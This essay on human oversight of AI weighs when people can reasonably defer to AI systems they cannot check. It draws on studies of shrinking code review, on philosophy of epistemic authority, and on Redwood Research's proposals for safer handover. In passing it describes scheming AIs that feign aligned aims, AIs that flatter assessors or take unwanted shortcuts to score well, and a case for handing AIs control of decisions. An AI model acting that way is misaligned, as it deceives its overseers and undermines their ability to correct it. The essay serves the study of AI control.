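Reviewers in experiments at least have time set aside for each argument. In software companies, a colleague usually reviews a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, before adding it to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

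The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. Each reviewer had about twice as many to handle, and the changes had become larger. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. When people reviewed a change, they increasingly approved it without comment.

Other organisations show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, the rate of comments on changes made with AI had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level, and the rate on other changes had fallen to 46%. About 80% of the changes without signs of AI still had a human reviewer, but for what the paper calls fleet operators, the share had fallen from about 50% to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most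 open-source changes that people made with AI had no explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for a project got their AI-assisted changes approved faster than its core members did, possibly because they took on easier tasks.

A reviewer may approve a change without comment because they checked it carefully and found nothing wrong, rather than out of deference. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely than before to reverse or fix a change after approving it, which might suggest that the reviews were still working.

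The steady rate of reversals is good evidence that the company did not have a surge of obvious faults, but much weaker evidence about how well reviewers caught faults. Suppose 5% of changes used to be faulty and reviewers caught 60% of those, so 2% of all changes were faulty and got through. If an AI then produced faulty changes only 2% of the time and reviewers approved everything, the same 2% would get through. The rate of reversals could stay the same even though reviewers had gone from catching most faults to catching none. Automated reviewers could also have caught faults that people missed.

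A reversal also requires somebody to notice the fault. A daily crash will get attention, but a security hole may go unnoticed for years, especially if fewer people have read the code closely. The study ended in the month the company reached its goal, which left little time for slow-developing problems in the newest changes to appear. Because the company was completing about twice as many changes per engineer, the same reversal rate means about twice as many reversals per engineer.

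To find out whether its reviewers were verifying the code, the company would have to measure how well they told good changes from faulty ones. It could occasionally mix changes with known faults in with good ones and count how many of each the reviewers approved. Somebody would have to remove the faulty changes before they reached customers.

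## When is it reasonable to defer to an AI that cannot be checked?

Suppose the company ran that test and found that its reviewers approved faulty changes about as often as good ones, while only 1% of the AI's changes were faulty. It could try to train better reviewers, or stop reviewing and accept whatever the AI wrote. Philosophers have long argued about when such deference is reasonable, though they have mostly considered deference to doctors, teachers and religious leaders.

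### Should the AI's verdict replace the overseer's own reasons?

Linda Zagzebski defends a strong form of deference called preemption. If someone is an authority for you on a subject, the fact that they believe something replaces your own reasons for or against it, rather than being weighed alongside them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority* describes such an authority as someone a conscientious person lets "stand in for" her in the search for truth.

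According to Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, to treat someone as an authority you must conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out yourself. The authority can also be an object, such as a GPS. A driver who treats a GPS as an authority may still have a hunch that the next left would be quicker, but she doesn't let the hunch affect her route.

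*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) adds that the authority's advantage has to be substantial. If you are right 78% of the time, you wouldn't normally treat someone who is right 80% of the time as an authority. You can also stop treating someone as an authority, as you should with a doctor who used to give sensible advice but now tells you to take 4,000 pills a day.

One objection to preemption is that an authority may not know everything you know. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly part of a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński did as he was told. The instructor knew the route by heart, but Bocheński couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered the calculation. Jennifer Lackey, in *To Preempt or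 Not to Preempt*, rejects any general policy. She thinks people shouldn't always replace their own reasons with an authority's, or always add the two together.

Lange argues that three familiar objections to preemption are more serious when the authority is an AI:

- **Uncritical deference.** Users may assume that an AI with an excellent record has already considered whatever they know, when it hasn't.
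- **Entrenched error.** People who have learned to trust a bad authority may judge it by the standards it taught them. An AI can make this worse by also shaping what they read and see.
- **Loss of any basis for spotting failure.** If a doctor sets aside her own reasoning and the AI gives her only a diagnosis, she has nothing left to compare it with.

The third objection has less force against current language models, which do give reasons, though these may not be what led to the answer.

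Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which an AI's output is one reason among others. In practice, he recommends deferring to a system of proven reliability unless the question lies outside the area in which people have validated it, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or the user has reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider. This is closer to preemption than the name suggests, because in all other cases the user simply defers. The last exception would apply if the overseer in the overtime dispute had read a letter about the employee's duties that the AI never saw. She would then have a good reason not to accept its verdict yet.

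### What an override costs

Defenders of preemption reply with the track-record argument, which a simple example supports. Suppose an AI and an overseer each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 95% of the time, the overseer is right 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated.

| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 570 | 380 |
| AI wrong | 30 | 20 |

The overseer and the AI disagree on 410 questions, and the AI is right on 380 of them. If the overseer overrides the AI each time, she corrects 30 errors and introduces 380. Only about 7% of her overrides are right, and overall accuracy falls from 95% to 60%.

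However, the value of her overrides depends on how often she is right on the questions she overrides, not on her accuracy across all 1,000. On yes-or-no questions, overrides improve accuracy if more than half of them are right. If she overrides 30 answers and is right about 20 of them, overall accuracy rises to 96%.

The table also shows that an overseer can weigh all the evidence without losing accuracy. When she and the AI disagree, the AI still has about a 93% chance of being right, so she will side with it if she weighs both opinions correctly. When they agree, the chance rises to about 97%. She loses accuracy only if she gives her own opinion too much weight.

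Ruth needs much stronger evidence than a general impression to overturn the AI's verdict. Suppose the AI tells her that 8,051 is prime, but she knows that 83 times 97 is 8,051. Preemption seems to require her to set the multiplication aside, which would be absurd. Its defenders can answer that the AI is not an authority for her on a question she can settle herself. Jäger describes a similar answer from the philosophers Constantin and Grundmann, about an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. They say the question is no longer within the astronomer's special domain once a layperson can look for herself. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose her authority even when people looked up and saw the comet she had predicted.

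The overseer can also withhold judgement whenever she and the AI disagree. She then accepts 590 of 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong (3.4%). That is a lower error rate than if she accepted all 1,000, of which 50 are wrong (5%), but it holds up 380 right answers. The delay may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for restaurant recommendations. In reply to a similar point by Arnon Keren, Zagzebski says that an authority can also report that the evidence is inconclusive, and that people should then withhold judgement too. For an AI, this works only if it accurately reports when it is unsure.

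### Committing to defer in advance

The overseer who overrode 30 answers gained because she chose them well. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people usually can't choose well. When AI systems advise them, they mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow the advice least where it would help them most. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, someone who feels certain that the ball costs 10 cents might well overrule an AI that correctly said 5.

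Himmelreich compares people who know that they misjudge difficulty to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Such people should commit to deferring before they see the cases. If they don't, he argues, third parties may make the commitment for them.

The argument for committing to defer to the AI is good where people's overrides have usually been wrong and the AI has done better on the same cases. An organisation can check this if it eventually learns the right answers. But in most of the experiments on reviewers, the main problem was that people accepted the AI's errors, and such a commitment would make that worse.

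An unconditional commitment also rules out Lange's exceptions. A hospital that committed to following an AI it had tested on adults' X-rays would have to follow it on a child's. A better rule would include the exceptions. For example, it could let doctors override the AI only if they can name a fact the AI didn't have or a test result that contradicts its answer. This would prevent overrides based on hunches but still allow one based on a check like Ruth's.

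Deferring can also make people worse at noticing when they shouldn't defer. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that the AI now does the work that gave them this practice. Lange hopes that experts will keep their skills if they have to watch for exceptions. That seems doubtful when the AI is wrong only once in a thousand cases, since an expert might not find an exception for months. She would get more practice by deciding some randomly chosen cases before seeing the AI's answer.

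### Checking the source instead of the answer

An overseer who can't check a particular answer from an AI may still be able to measure how often the AI is right. Suppose she randomly picks 300 questions of the kind she wants to ask, gets the correct answers from an independent source, and finds that the AI answers all 300 correctly. An AI that was wrong more than 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of doing this. She would need about 3,000 questions, all answered correctly, to establish an error rate below 0.1% with the same confidence.

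She has then verified that the AI is reliable on this kind of question, because an unreliable one would probably have failed. When she accepts its next answer, she is still deferring to the AI, but for a reason she has checked. Omar would be in the same position if he had tested the AI's arithmetic himself instead of hearing about its record from the AI.

Deciding which questions are of the same kind is the hard part. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports experiments in which people took an AI's success on a task that humans find hard, or its failure on one that humans find easy, as strong evidence about its overall performance. This can be misleading, because different tasks may be hard for an AI. A model that proves a famous theorem may still give poor advice about a company's budget.

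Some questions can't be checked now but can be checked later. If an AI gives an 80% probability to each of 200 events over the next year, the overseer can count how many happen. If the AI is well calibrated, about 160 should. The count comes too late to help her judge those forecasts beforehand, but she can use it to decide how far to trust the next 200.

### Questions without an answer key

For many important questions, nobody will ever have a list of correct answers. An AI company may ask its model whether to delay a product for more safety research, or what the company would owe to AI systems if they turned out to be conscious. If the company uses the model's track record to decide whether to trust the answer, it has to assume that success on questions people can check carries over to questions they can't.

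An AI's skill in subjects where people can check its answers may not carry over to subjects where they can't. Developers can train a model thoroughly on programming and mathematics because they can tell which answers are right. In philosophy they often have only human opinions to train it on, so the model may end up less skilled at philosophy than at programming or mathematics, or learn to repeat the mistakes in those opinions.

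A model might also have learned to aim for something other than the truth. Suppose an overseer thinks an AI is equally likely to be trying to find the right answer or to give whatever answer its assessors will approve. If the assessors have an answer key, both kinds of AI will give the right answer, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and even 10,000 correct answers won't help her tell which kind she has. But if she asks whether a company's plan is reckless, an AI that aims for the truth might say yes, while one that aims for approval might say whatever the directors want to hear.

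An AI's good record on checkable questions is still some evidence that it will do well on questions nobody can check, because it shows that the AI has certain abilities and rules out some kinds of carelessness. People also learn mostly from feedback on things that others can check, and many still show good judgement elsewhere. But we have much less experience of which traits tend to go together in AI systems than in people.

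### How to make deference safer

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, considers an extreme form of deference in which AI systems do almost all the work of building their successors, managing the risks from AI and deciding on strategy. Much of this work is hard to check because it involves confusing concepts and gives little feedback on whether it is going well.

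Greenblatt and Stastny want the AIs not to be scheming, which means pretending to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing their own. They also want the AIs to be competent and to make a real effort even on work that nobody can check. Their essay is mostly about this second requirement. It assumes that developers have separately dealt with scheming and anything else that would make an AI's behaviour in tests misleading.

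Given that assumption, they suggest several kinds of test:

- Developers could give the AI research problems in a field that people understand better, such as string theory, after removing the known results from its training data. Experts could then judge whether it made real progress.
- They could ask it to reproduce or improve on difficult conceptual research that its authors never published.
- They could give it an easy opportunity to score well by doing something its developers wouldn't want, and see whether it took it.
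- They could ask it to make forecasts without having trained it to do so. The answers are easy to score later, but getting them right takes some of the same judgement as strategy.

They also propose studying how much an AI's behaviour depends on how carefully its work is checked in training. For example, developers could train three copies of a model, with reviewers spending ten minutes, an hour and a day respectively on each piece of work. Experts could then spend a month examining what each copy does on a harder task. If all three do well, the developers have some reason to hope that good work doesn't depend on close checking. If the copies checked less thoroughly do much worse, even the best one may do badly on work that no reviewer can check.

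A short trial can cover a lot of work because AIs work fast. If developers planned to defer for five months to AIs working at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial would contain about four years' worth of human work. The AIs would then have to stay reliable for only five times as long as in the trial. The main difficulty is that people could need many months or even years to check the trial's work, if judging ideas is nearly as hard as coming up with them.

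Greenblatt and Stastny expect these tests to help developers improve their AIs, but not to provide high assurance. The case for deference also depends heavily on the assumption about scheming. They think that if a developer is careful and has months to prepare, most of the remaining risk comes from scheming. A scheming AI could pass every test on the list, so the tests can't justify deference unless developers have some other way to rule out scheming.

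### The case for handing over early

Greenblatt and Stastny think developers should hand over to roughly the least capable AIs that can do the work, instead of first building much more capable ones. Less capable AIs are probably less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. They would still be fast, and they could spend a long time working out whether it was safe to build anything smarter. Greenblatt and Stastny argue that having AIs work 500 times as fast as people, rather than 20 times, would save little total time, because people would first need months to prepare.

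It also warns that companies may be biased in the other direction, because handing decisions to an AI sounds more frightening than training a stronger one. A company might therefore keep training stronger models while putting off work on making deference safe.

The argument assumes that time is short. Greenblatt and Stastny say that deferring in a rush would carry huge risks and that more time for safety research would be much better. But waiting is also risky if a company faces a less careful rival. Suppose another month of preparation would cut the chance of a disastrous handover from 20% to 15%. The month would be worth taking if it raised the chance of a disaster caused by a rival by 3 percentage points, but not if it raised that chance by 8.

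On this reasoning, it can be reasonable to act on an AI's advice without having good reason to believe it. Greenblatt and Stastny even allow that it could make sense to defer to AIs that are probably scheming when there is almost no time left. An overseer who did this would be gambling because her other options looked worse, and she should not describe her decision as evidence that the AI was right.

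One objection to early handover is that small flaws could grow. Greenblatt and Stastny hope for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs that start out good enough make their successors more trustworthy, and those successors do the same. They tentatively estimate that, given a good start and about a month's lead over rivals, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. But this estimate isn't based on any record of past handovers. If the first AIs shared a subtle mistake with the people who trained them, they might pass it on to their successors while believing they were improving them.

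Another objection is that experts on AI safety disagree so much that matching their judgement may not be good enough. Greenblatt and Stastny reply that AIs could pursue several approaches at once, and that experiments would settle many of the disagreements. They suggest that poor judgement within the range of reasonable experts might slow the work by a factor of five without making it fail. This seems plausible for disputes that experiments can settle, but less so for disputes about whether to run a dangerous experiment.

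The developer may also not want honest advice. An AI with good judgement might conclude that its developer has been reckless, and the developer would then have a reason to train it not to say so. People who later deferred to that AI would be relying on advice that left out this warning.

These problems are easier to manage if people hand over only some of the work. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that people could keep making the strategic decisions until later AIs are ready to make them. People could also keep working alongside the AIs at first and compare the results.

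### Should people defer to an AI about ethics?

Greenblatt and Stastny want people to keep control of long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the world. They want AIs to deal with urgent dangers while letting people correct them or shut them down. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones, because AIs could become wiser, kinder and faster than any human.

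Bentham's Bulldog sets conditions for deferring to AIs that cannot be checked. There should be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, and they should have stable preferences but be willing to change their values in response to good arguments. They should also be good at philosophy and have already made good decisions when less was at stake, for example in running a company.

It is hard to see how anyone could confirm that the AIs were good enough at ethics. Running a company well is evidence of competence, but it doesn't establish good ethical judgment, since a ruthless manager can also make a profit. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers can recognise a clever argument or a missed objection, but they disagree about which conclusions are right. In population ethics, for instance, one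 view implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be the best possible outcome, while another implies that it could be worse than having no people at all. If an AI chose one of these views, philosophers who held the other might think it had made a terrible mistake, and they would have no established answer to check it against.

Zagzebski thinks people can reasonably take moral beliefs on authority, as they do other beliefs. She says people in very different periods of history can recognise wise people such as Socrates and the Buddha. But people have had more than two thousand years to discuss those teachers and live by their advice. Zagzebski also distinguishes moral belief from moral understanding, which nobody can get from testimony alone. An overseer who accepted an AI's moral verdict without understanding it would find it hard to tell when a new case called for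 a different verdict.

Bentham's Bulldog compares handing power to AIs with electing representatives, who also make decisions on other people's behalf. But voters don't have to prove in advance that a representative will govern well, because they can vote her out if she doesn't. In the handover Bentham's Bulldog describes, AIs would eventually control the legal system, so people who came to regret it might have no way to reverse it.
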